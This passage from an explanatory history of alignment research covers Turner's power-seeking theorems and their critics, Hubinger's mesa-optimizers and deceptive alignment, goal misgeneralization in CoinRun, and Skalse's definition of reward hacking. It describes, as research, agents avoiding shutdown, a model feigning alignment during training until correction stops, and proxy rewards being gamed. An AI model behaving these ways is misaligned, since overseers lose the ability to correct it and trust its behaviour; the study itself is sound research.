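These experiments showed that AUP agents behaved cautiously, but they did not show what problem caution solves. Turner's third chapter adapts Hadfield-Menell's game, in which only the human knows the true reward function. In Turner's variant, the robot can learn nothing about that function until the human reveals it in full at a random later time. He proved that the robot's best policy before then balances the reward it currently expects against its average ability to pursue whatever the human might turn out to want.

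If the human has the same probability p of revealing the goal at each step, λ corresponds to the odds p/(1 − p). A 50% chance gives a weight of 1, and a 10% chance gives one ninth. A robot that expects correction soon should therefore be more careful to keep its options open. The dissertation concludes the opposite, that a robot should be more cautious the later it expects correction, but the formula doesn't support this.

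Turner tested the idea by correcting agents after ten steps and scoring them on 1,000 random reward functions. AUP beat an ordinary agent on 780 of them in the crate world, but on only 493 in the world with the pacing human. He didn't claim to have derived AUP from the game, and he called some of its design choices "more of an art than a science".

By the time of the interview, he had also become less hopeful that impact measures could protect against very capable AI. He told Filan that an impact limit works like a knob, and that competing companies would keep turning it up.

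### How the impact work led to power

After the experiments, Turner still couldn't explain why an agent's ability to pursue random goals should have anything to do with vases and crates when he wrote the first paper. He told Filan that he wrote the paper on power to find out. He worked through tiny Markov decision processes by hand and realized that whatever explained AUP would also bear on instrumental convergence, which he called a classic part of the discussion of AI alignment.

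He thought he had more of an instinct than his colleagues at Oregon State for noticing philosophical confusion about a concept or missing detail in an important argument. When an argument for AI risk seemed to hold, he wanted to know how to "drive a car through" it by finding a condition he could avoid. He then looked for the smallest example that still confused him. He didn't start by searching the literature, because he assumed that such a small community had left most things unexamined. For about a year, he tried every three months or so to generalize the power results, and succeeded on about the third attempt.

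In between, he returned to AUP, which he called his "more conventional thesis work". He did not explain the label, but a plausible reason is that AUP resembles a typical machine learning thesis, with an algorithm compared against others on benchmarks, while the work on power began with the question of what "power" means.

### Instrumental convergence before 2019

Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives", a 2008 conference paper, that AI systems with widely different goals would seek power and resources. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A popular illustration came from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to prove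 the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

Bostrom's statement moves from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent would pursue power. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates these claims in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

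Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of MIRI attempted an early formal version in 2015. They divided the universe into regions and gave a superintelligent agent a separate utility function for each. The agent moves resources between regions and maximizes the total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three things:

1. Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about never makes its plan worse, as long as the taking pays for itself.
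2. If the agent can use those resources to gain something elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
3. This remains true of a region the agent does care about, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose there.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a 1 in any region to get a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each region by the number of 1s there, multiplied by the region's weight. If the region where humans live has weight 1 and another has weight 3, the agent gains 2 points per time step for every 1 it destroys in the human region and recreates in the other.

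Thorstad found this plausible but not new, noting that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The human region fares badly in the example only because of the weights. If it had the highest weight, the agent would move resources toward humans. The theorems cover an agent with particular values, so on their own they can't establish anything about agents in general.

### Power as an average

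In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked what an optimal agent would do for each possible reward function in the same environment, and whether most of these agents would behave alike in some way. Skeptics, including Yann LeCun, had suggested that worries about power-hungry machines came from imagining them as human. If optimal agents tended to seek power across arbitrary reward functions, the reason would have to be the structure of the environment.

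They took power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, and defined it as an average. Draw a reward function at random from some distribution, work out the best value V\*(s) that an agent in state s could reach, and average over all the draws. Two adjustments complete the definition:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent gives heavy weight to distant rewards.

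Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave gets that state's reward forever, so its power is the average of one draw, ½. If it can instead move to either of two states and stay there, it chooses the one with the higher reward, and its power is the average of the larger of two draws, ⅔. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

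The definition also captures partial control. Turner's example includes a state where the agent can either stay there or move back and forth between it and a neighboring state, but can't stay at the neighbor. When γ is 0.9, this state has a power of about 0.59.

### The symmetry argument

The robot that could go to the kitchen, go to the library or be switched off is a small case of the theorem. Suppose a similar robot is at a junction. On the left is a single final state, "off", and on the right is a hallway leading to two rooms. The robot stays in whichever room it enters, and it is so patient that only its final state matters. With independent uniform rewards, as before, going right is optimal two times in three. Going right also leads to more power, ⅔ instead of ½.

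The uniform draw isn't essential. Any three different rewards, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. "Off" gets the 0.9 in two of them, and a room gets it in the other four. The count is the same for any three different numbers.

The general proof swaps rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of "off" and the first room gives the first room the highest reward, so going right becomes better. This pairs each reward function that favors left with its own reward function that favors right, so going left can never be better for a majority of reward functions. Because the right side has an extra room, some reward functions that favor right are not paired with one that favors left, and going right can be better for a majority.

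Turner and his co-authors proved that optimal policies tend to favor the side with more options in any environment where that side contains a copy of the other side's options, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. For any distribution over reward functions, at least half of its rearrangements favor the larger side or are indifferent. This covers even an engineer who is certain to reward only "off", but it doesn't imply that this engineer's agent will avoid being switched off. Rearranging that reward function gives three versions, and two of them reward a room.

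An Alignment Forum reader spent a month studying the work, with Turner answering questions. He wrote in *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* that the forum had led him to think impact measures were Turner's main subject, but that he found the power results more exciting. A comment under the post corrected its summary, explaining that the results on which actions are optimal hold for every distribution, while the results on power need the rewards to be bounded so that the average exists.

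The copy must be exact for the result to hold however much the agent discounts the future. Turner's example was phoning a friend. You can ask for a lift to the shops or tell the friend to get out of your life. If you tell the friend to get out of your life, you have all the same options afterward except the lift, so one set of options fits inside the other. Real environments rarely contain such exact copies. The theorem has weaker requirements for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, since it compares only where they can end up. In Pac-Man, dying to a ghost now leads to one game-over screen, whereas surviving leads to many later ones, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

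### Turner's own limits on the theorem

The Pac-Man argument depends on whether the game's final screen varies with how the player dies, a detail unrelated to danger. Filan pointed out that the screen might always be the same. Turner agreed that the agent would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, at least if it cares only about its long-run average reward. He called this a fact about the setting, and agreed that such farsighted agents are then a poor model of what to expect from smart ones. He would switch to agents that discount the future slightly, and suspected, without a proof, that a near-copy would be enough for a slightly weaker result.

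Optimal agents don't always seek power. If you could teleport to every place on Earth except one, taking a moment to upgrade your teleporter to reach that place too would increase your power. But it would waste time unless you wanted to go there.

The tendency to seek power also depends on what the reward function can score. If it can score the agent's entire history of actions and observations, the tendency disappears, at least in deterministic environments, because every action is optimal for as many reward functions as any other. The tendency returns when the function scores only observations. Turner thought this was a reason to consider agents that choose actions people would approve of, instead of agents that rank outcomes.

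The theorem also leaves out other agents, although the fear is that machines will take power from people. Turner supervised preliminary work by Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs add up to a constant. In chess, for example, two bad players each have the power to win, because each could beat the other's current strategy. Their total power falls as they improve, until it equals the constant at a Nash equilibrium. Turner said he still didn't understand games in which everyone can gain at once, which is the case that matters for anyone who expects AI to make people better off.

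Turner told Filan that the paper by itself shouldn't change anyone's view of the risks from real AI much, since it concerns optimal policies and agents that can see everything. In the introduction to his dissertation, he put the probability that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but said he would not make the full case there. That estimate is his own judgment and doesn't follow from the theorems.

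### Agents that aren't optimal

No real system is optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli addressed this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), which became the fifth chapter of the dissertation. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as a reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

The argument doesn't require the robot at the junction to be optimal. Suppose it chooses better final states more often but sometimes makes mistakes. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, it might choose them with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. Across the six ways of assigning the rewards, each final state gets each probability twice, so the robot chooses "off" with an average probability of one third and one of the rooms with an average probability of two thirds. The averages are the same for a robot that settles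 for any outcome above some threshold, provided it treats all three states alike. The argument doesn't apply to a robot that always turns left whatever its rewards, because that robot isn't retargetable.

The chapter also shows that as more power is at stake, a larger share of parameter settings lead an agent to seek it. This removes the objection that the original theorem describes only perfect agents. The chapter does not show that training a large neural network works this way, which Turner and Tadepalli offered as speculation. They suggested that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

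### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad treats the speculation as a conjecture that needs its own detailed argument. He raises five objections to power-seeking theorems in general and applies them to Turner's. He disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argued that the theorem instead supports a claim about agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and his co-authors wrote that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but called this a conjecture. Thorstad also cited the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that agents may tend to preserve their options but argued that disempowering people might not preserve options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

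Thorstad's objection about designers is more basic. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of a reward function, but an agent acts on the rewards it has, and what it would do under rearranged rewards is irrelevant to it. Counting rearrangements is informative only if they reflect something about how agents come to have their goals. Engineers may find it hard to choose a good reward function, but that "must be argued for, not assumed".

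Turner's position in the interview partly answers this. The theorem also covers goals that a system learns in training, which may differ from the ones its designers wrote down. He also showed that, for any utility function, the vast majority of its rearrangements lead to power-seeking, which suggests that safe goals are rare. But neither the theorem nor its extension addresses how likely engineers are to produce a safe goal, so Thorstad is right that this part of the case needs separate evidence.

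Turner illustrated the point with an example he called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else, and by the same theorem most reward functions favor going in. At his junction, replacing "off" with three such states makes going left optimal three times in five.

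Thorstad offered Turner two possible replies. Turner could say that a sophisticated agent would treat all the dream states as one because they are much the same, but then counting states no longer predicts behavior and the argument about shutdown fails. Or he could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which would give engineers a simple way to make them harmless. Filan's question about the game-over screens exposed the same weakness, because there too the prediction changes with the number of states someone uses to describe an ending. Turner had already conceded this for Pac-Man. A defender could respond that the harmless states would have to matter to the agent as separate outcomes, and that a goal learned in training might not distinguish one imaginary sheep from the next. That is sensible, but it amounts to the first of Thorstad's two replies, so it gives up the pure counting argument.

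His two remaining objections concern the agents. The first is that the model treats them as clever enough to overpower humanity but describes them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. The second is that it leaves out morality. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three of the four options are wrong, but nobody would predict from this that a moderately decent person will probably do something wrong. Turner's theorem does allow for moral agents, since it counts moral reward functions, but it gives a moral function no more weight than any of its rearrangements. How often real training produces something like a moral function therefore remains an empirical question.

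## 2018 to 2024: Learned objectives and reward hacking at Oxford and Cambridge

Turner's theorems describe what agents would do for each goal they might have, but not which goals training gives them. Evan Hubinger, who attended the July 2018 workshop in Berkeley as a MIRI intern, took up that question with four co-authors in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). They asked when a trained neural network would pursue an objective of its own, and how that objective might differ from the one its programmers chose.

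In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger described how the paper came about. He had read LessWrong since about the end of high school and ran the effective altruism club at Harvey Mudd College. At an effective altruism conference he met people from MIRI, who invited him to a programming internship. During the internship he attended the MIRI Summer Fellows program, where people were discussing "optimization daemons", the possibility that a model trained on one objective might end up pursuing another. He wrote the paper with several others at the program, and has since named Vladimir Mikulik as one of his collaborators.

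It is harder to establish where Hubinger's co-authors Chris van Merwijk, Mikulik and Joar Skalse were studying or working. The title page gives no affiliations, only a note that MIRI supported the research. The paper marks the three and Hubinger as equal contributors and lists Scott Garrabrant, of MIRI's staff, separately. The three don't appear in MIRI's workshop lists, so Hubinger's account is the best evidence of how the group met, but it doesn't give their affiliations either.

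Hubinger then interned with Paul Christiano at OpenAI and joined MIRI. MIRI by then kept its research private by default, but Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that it had agreed to make an exception for his work. He had moved to Anthropic by the time of Filan's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

### Base objectives and mesa-optimizers

Programmers train a neural network by choosing an objective function that scores its performance and a learning algorithm that adjusts its parameters to raise the score. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what designers optimized a system to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

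They called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. One network trained on mazes might learn rules of thumb about when to turn left, while another might learn to look at the whole maze, search through the possible paths and pick the best one. Both networks could do well, but only the second is an optimizer.

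That second case involves two optimizers. The learning algorithm, called the base optimizer, selects among networks according to the base objective. The network it finds is a mesa-optimizer (the authors took "mesa" as the Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"), and it selects among paths according to its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective emerges from training because it happened to produce good scores.

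Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms for spreading their genes, and it produced human brains that can make plans. But people mostly plan for other things, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the comparison would not hold up under close scrutiny and that they meant it only to explain the concepts.

A simpler example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to a door or to a red object. If it goes to a red object, its skill at mazes has carried over, but it is pursuing the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues called such a system pseudo-aligned.

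The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem is to close the one between the base objective and what the programmers intended. A reward function that favored red objects by mistake would be a failure of outer alignment.

The paper also defined a behavioral objective as the objective that an observer with perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one, since it perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. The concept came from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written at DeepMind, where David Krueger was an intern. So the MIRI group was already borrowing from industry researchers, and Krueger later helped write the academic version of the group's idea.

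Hubinger and colleagues preferred to define optimizers by their internal workings, and Hubinger explained why in an interview with Filan (2021). Two networks can behave identically on every training example, as the door-seeker and the red-seeker do, but differently elsewhere. Training scores can't distinguish them, so which one the learning algorithm finds depends on its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of network it tends to favor when several fit equally well. Hubinger thought researchers could reason about those biases only if they knew what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that training selects for behavior and that researchers understand very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed, and called the focus on behavior a problem with machine learning.

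### Deceptive alignment

The most worrying form of pseudo-alignment was deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues the base objective only as a means to some other goal. In Hubinger's example, programmers train a model to reach the end of a maze, but it learns to seek the green arrow that marks the end in the training mazes. The usual remedy is to train the model with the arrow somewhere else. A simple arrow-seeker then goes to the wrong place, and training corrects it.

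A more sophisticated arrow-seeker might work out that it is in training. Suppose 100 training mazes remain and it will face 10,000 after its release. If it goes for the arrow now, training will change its objective and it will stop collecting arrows. If it instead goes to the end of each training maze, it gives up at most 100 arrows and can collect 10,000 later. It therefore behaves exactly like a model with the objective the programmers intended, until nobody is correcting it. This strategy makes sense only if its objective includes arrows in future mazes and it expects the corrections to stop.

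The paper contained arguments and definitions but no experiment that produced such a model. Hubinger and colleagues could point to networks whose designers had built in planning procedures, and to research in which networks had learned optimization algorithms, but they called the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood".

### The coin at the end of the level

Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco each had the idea of demonstrating the problem in trained agents. AI Safety Camp, a program that forms small research teams, brought them together with Lee Sharkey and Jacob Pfau. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues), first appeared in 2021 and was published at a leading machine learning conference the next year. The team trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has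 to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin.

The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing a route. The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn.

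Because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, Langosco and colleagues measured how often a policy would collect an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

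The agent's behavior fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable to tell the two apart. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked through it every time. PPO, the training algorithm, uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though PPO uses the critic's estimates to train the actor.

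In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape, much like the red-seeker in the earlier paper's example. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys, and its training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

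### What the behavioral definition left out

Langosco and colleagues traced public discussion of goal misgeneralization back to posts by Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2016. The cheese maze came from Hubinger's 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, and the keys and chests came from a 2019 post there by Matthew Barnett. Langosco and colleagues thanked Hubinger and Rohin Shah for guidance throughout the project, and Shah proposed the name "goal misgeneralization".

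Krueger, by then at Cambridge and a critic of the forums' isolation from academia, joined after the first preprint. He proposed the formal definition, designed one of the maze experiments and did much of the writing. The definition uses a method by Laurent Orseau, Leike's former collaborator on Thompson sampling, and two other researchers. Orseau also joined the project. The method compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. On the first, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R. On the second, it is a device following a fixed rule d that links what it observes to what it does. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability, averaged over the possible goals or rules:

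p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d), summed over rules d

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation is more probable on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a small gridworld. A policy that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. For a policy that could follow only one route and otherwise moved at random, the probability was about 7%.

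This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so it covers the CoinRun agent whether it searches through possible plans or has just learned a habit of moving right. Hubinger and colleagues had considered that distinction essential. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". They also pointed out that their definition would miss a mesa-optimizer that pursued the right objective by undesirable means.

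The definition's largest omission is deceptive alignment. A deceptive model wouldn't count as a failure while it was still earning high reward. It might meet the definition after it stopped pretending, but the definition wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that had learned to run to the right without any deception. The researchers did gain a claim that anyone with a graphics processor could check, since each training run took about 30 hours on one.

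Krueger also ran a lab at Cambridge that brought in younger researchers. Thomas Bush was a research assistant there under Krueger's supervision before he began a doctorate at Oxford, according to his own page, *Thomas Bush*. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, another research assistant in the lab, started a doctorate at Oxford in 2024, according to his Oxford page, *Matthew Farrugia-Roberts*.

### Skalse at Oxford

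Skalse worked on outer alignment, the other half of the 2019 vocabulary. According to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*, he completed his Oxford doctorate in 2025 under the computer scientist Alessandro Abate and was also a member of the Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he wrote that most of his main doctoral research aimed at a theoretical foundation for reward learning, the field that tries to infer reward functions from data about what people want. Posting on the forum as logical lunatic, he said this agenda could get "pretty close to solving outer alignment".

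Skalse and Krueger, who was not his supervisor, contributed equally to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which defined the term. Designers rarely write down exactly what they want, and instead train the system on a proxy. The paper examines whether improving the proxy score could ever make things worse.

Let J₁(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total under the proxy. The pair is hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

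J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, or score them differently when they are equally good, but it may never reverse their order. Skalse and colleagues made the definition independent of how the system learns because nobody can predict the path that training will take.

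In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never gives a worse set of rooms a higher score than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

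A proxy that ignores small differences in value can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on the numbers. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

### Three policies and a coin flip

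The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Skalse and colleagues used three policies, A, B and C, where the true reward ranks A above B and B above C, and the proxy ranks A first and ties the other two. The cleaning robot gives a concrete version:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy (kitchen ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 |
| B: clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
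| C: clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 20%, otherwise C | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The proxy never reverses the true order of A, B and C. But it ranks the policy in the last row above B, even though B is better for the owner.

Giving the kitchen half a point doesn't solve the problem. A is then worth 2.5 by the proxy and B is worth 0.5. A robot that does A a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.625 by the proxy, which beats B, but its true reward is 0.75, against 1 for B. The true value of B is a third of the value of A. Unless the proxy has the same ratio, the two reward functions will rank B and some random choice between A and C in opposite orders. Matching the ratio requires giving the kitchen a full point, which makes the proxy the same as the true reward.

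The theorem generalizes this. If the set of policies includes all the stochastic ones, which choose their actions at random with any probabilities, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it values all policies equally. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.)

The argument above assumes that the robot can flip a coin once and stick with the result. The policies in the theorem are stationary, so they choose afresh in each state without remembering earlier choices. In a hallway, a robot that flips a coin at the start walks all the way left or all the way right, while one that flips a coin at every step wanders back and forth. Skalse and colleagues therefore needed a different proof:

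1. For each state and action, count how often a policy is expected to take that action in that state, giving less weight to later steps. The policy's total reward is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.
2. Treat the visit counts as the coordinates of a point, so that each policy has a location. Because the total reward is a weighted sum, all the policies with the same true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do all the policies with the same proxy reward.
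3. Take a policy whose neighbors in every direction are also available. If the two flat surfaces through it are tilted relative to each other, they divide the neighborhood into wedges, and in one of these the true reward is lower and the proxy is higher. The pair is then hackable.
4. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same flat surfaces. The weighted sums make this hold everywhere and not just near the chosen policy, so the two functions rank all policies alike.

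The proof requires only one small region in which every neighboring policy is available. Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that set contains such a region. The same is true of policies that are almost, but not quite, deterministic.

If the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. As the kitchen's value in the table falls from 1 point, the order of A, B and C stays the same until the value reaches 0, where B ties with C. Below 0, B and C switch places. Setting the value to 0 therefore gives a proxy that differs from the true reward but is still unhackable.

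### How strict should the definition be?

Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions "are almost certainly hackable" and recommended using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release. They acknowledged that their definition was arguably too strict because it covers even policies that score badly on the proxy but do enormous good, which training is unlikely to produce. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They also wrote that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and that in practice people had usually been able to avoid it.

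Later researchers disagreed about whether to keep the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) called the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argued that a definition should specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) kept the definition and called it canonical, but applied it to a set of just two policies, the best one under the learned reward and a reference policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out useful safe proxies only when the set of policies is large.

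Skalse next tried limiting the amount of optimization. He was the last author of a paper by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* studies cases where the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then falls. If policies are points, as in the proof, a reward function is an arrow in the direction in which reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two rewards differ. Training moves the policy along the proxy's arrow until it reaches the limits of what is possible in the environment. The policy then has to move along those limits, in directions further and further from the proxy's arrow.

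As long as the policy moves in a direction within 90° − θ of the proxy's arrow, that direction is within 90° of the true reward's arrow, so the true reward is still rising. Beyond that angle, the true reward may be falling, and training should stop. Suppose θ is 30° and the proxy points due east. If the limits force the policy to move 70° north of east and the true reward points 30° south of east, the angle between them is 100° and the true reward is falling. But if the true reward points 30° north of east, the angle is only 40°, and stopping would give up a real gain.

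In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall every time, but it sacrificed 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Designers would also need to know roughly how wrong their proxy was, and they often don't.

Krueger, Abate and Skalse later coauthored a 2025 paper, listed in ML Anthology's *Skalse, Joar Max Viktor*, whose subtitle is its conclusion, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the shortfall from the best reward the system could have earned.

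### Old problems with new names?

A machine learning researcher could object that none of this was new. Models often fail on data that differ from their training data (distribution shift), and agents had been exploiting badly written rewards for years. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from the papers themselves. Langosco and colleagues called failure under distribution shift a well-established limitation of deep learning, and cited earlier work on networks that rely on shortcuts. Skalse and colleagues cited a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups, and a 2022 study that tested flawed rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five. Hubinger described inner alignment as one type of robustness problem.

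Filan put to Hubinger the objection that developers could train a model under the conditions in which they will use it, and that generalization bounds, which are theorems about performance on new examples, limit how badly it can then do. Hubinger replied that these theorems assume the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, but the world keeps changing, if only because the date changes. Continuing to train the model after its release doesn't remove the problem, because the model still has to act on each new case before anyone can correct it. He worried that it could make a mistake too serious to undo.

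Langosco and colleagues replied more specifically that research on distribution shift had mostly not distinguished an agent that stops functioning in a new environment from one that functions well but pursues the wrong goal. The first can cause accidents, but the second can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The second failure also differs from reward misspecification, because the reward in CoinRun was correct and the agent scored badly on it. An agent that exploits a bad reward function scores well on that function.

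The distinction is real, but the CoinRun results partly support the objection. Varied training data is a standard remedy for distribution shift, and it worked with only 2% of the levels changed. It would help less against a deceptive model, which would also behave well on the varied levels, but the CoinRun experiments didn't involve one.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on reward hacking added to existing theory. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of what people care about can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. They assumed that each additional unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before and takes more resources to get. Skalse and colleagues needed no such assumptions about the environment, but they proved only that optimizing the proxy could lower the true reward, not that it would.

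## 2021 to 2026: New doctoral work on agent foundations and the move to AI companies

By the time Skalse and his co-authors defined reward hacking in 2022, MIRI had lost confidence in its own research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its chief executive, wrote that the research program MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the program to keep it as their main work.

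### MIRI turns to policy

Soares was describing a program that relied heavily on engineering, unlike the earlier work on logic. But MIRI did not make logic its main work again. After two years of looking for better plans, it decided in 2023 to focus on persuading governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably be "a higher priority for MIRI than research going forward".

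Malo Bourgon, who had succeeded Soares, gave two reasons for the change. MIRI's staff had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public was more receptive than they had expected. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

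MIRI's new objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). One staff member dissented in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term lay in research. The dissenter thought that building a consensus among academics and AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

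MIRI continued some research. Harlan Stewart, who took over its newsletter in 2024, announced a new team to work on the technical side of regulation. MIRI hoped the team would have five to eight people by the end of the year. That December, a member of MIRI's communications team commented on a forum post by Roko (2024) that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

The strategy update doesn't explain what happened to the workshops and internships that had brought students to MIRI. MIRI's list of research workshops ends in July 2018. The update says MIRI had helped set up a shared office for other safety organizations, and often advised researchers and engineers who didn't fit its own unusual research to apply to one of them, Redwood Research. When Hubinger left MIRI, he said that he wished it would hire more researchers and that its hiring standard was too high.

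Other groups now run the gatherings. Posts under LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* tag include the 2025 proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and an invitation to talks by the fellows of Dovetail, a small team led by Alex Altair. Anyone can read the forum, but knowing someone in the field still helps a newcomer get in. Altair told the publication *Transformer* that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet".

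### Decisions without unlimited thought

Researchers kept working on MIRI's mathematical questions after MIRI stopped prioritizing them. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student of Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with Conitzer and MIRI's Abram Demski on how an agent should choose when it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, a problem that logical induction had left open.

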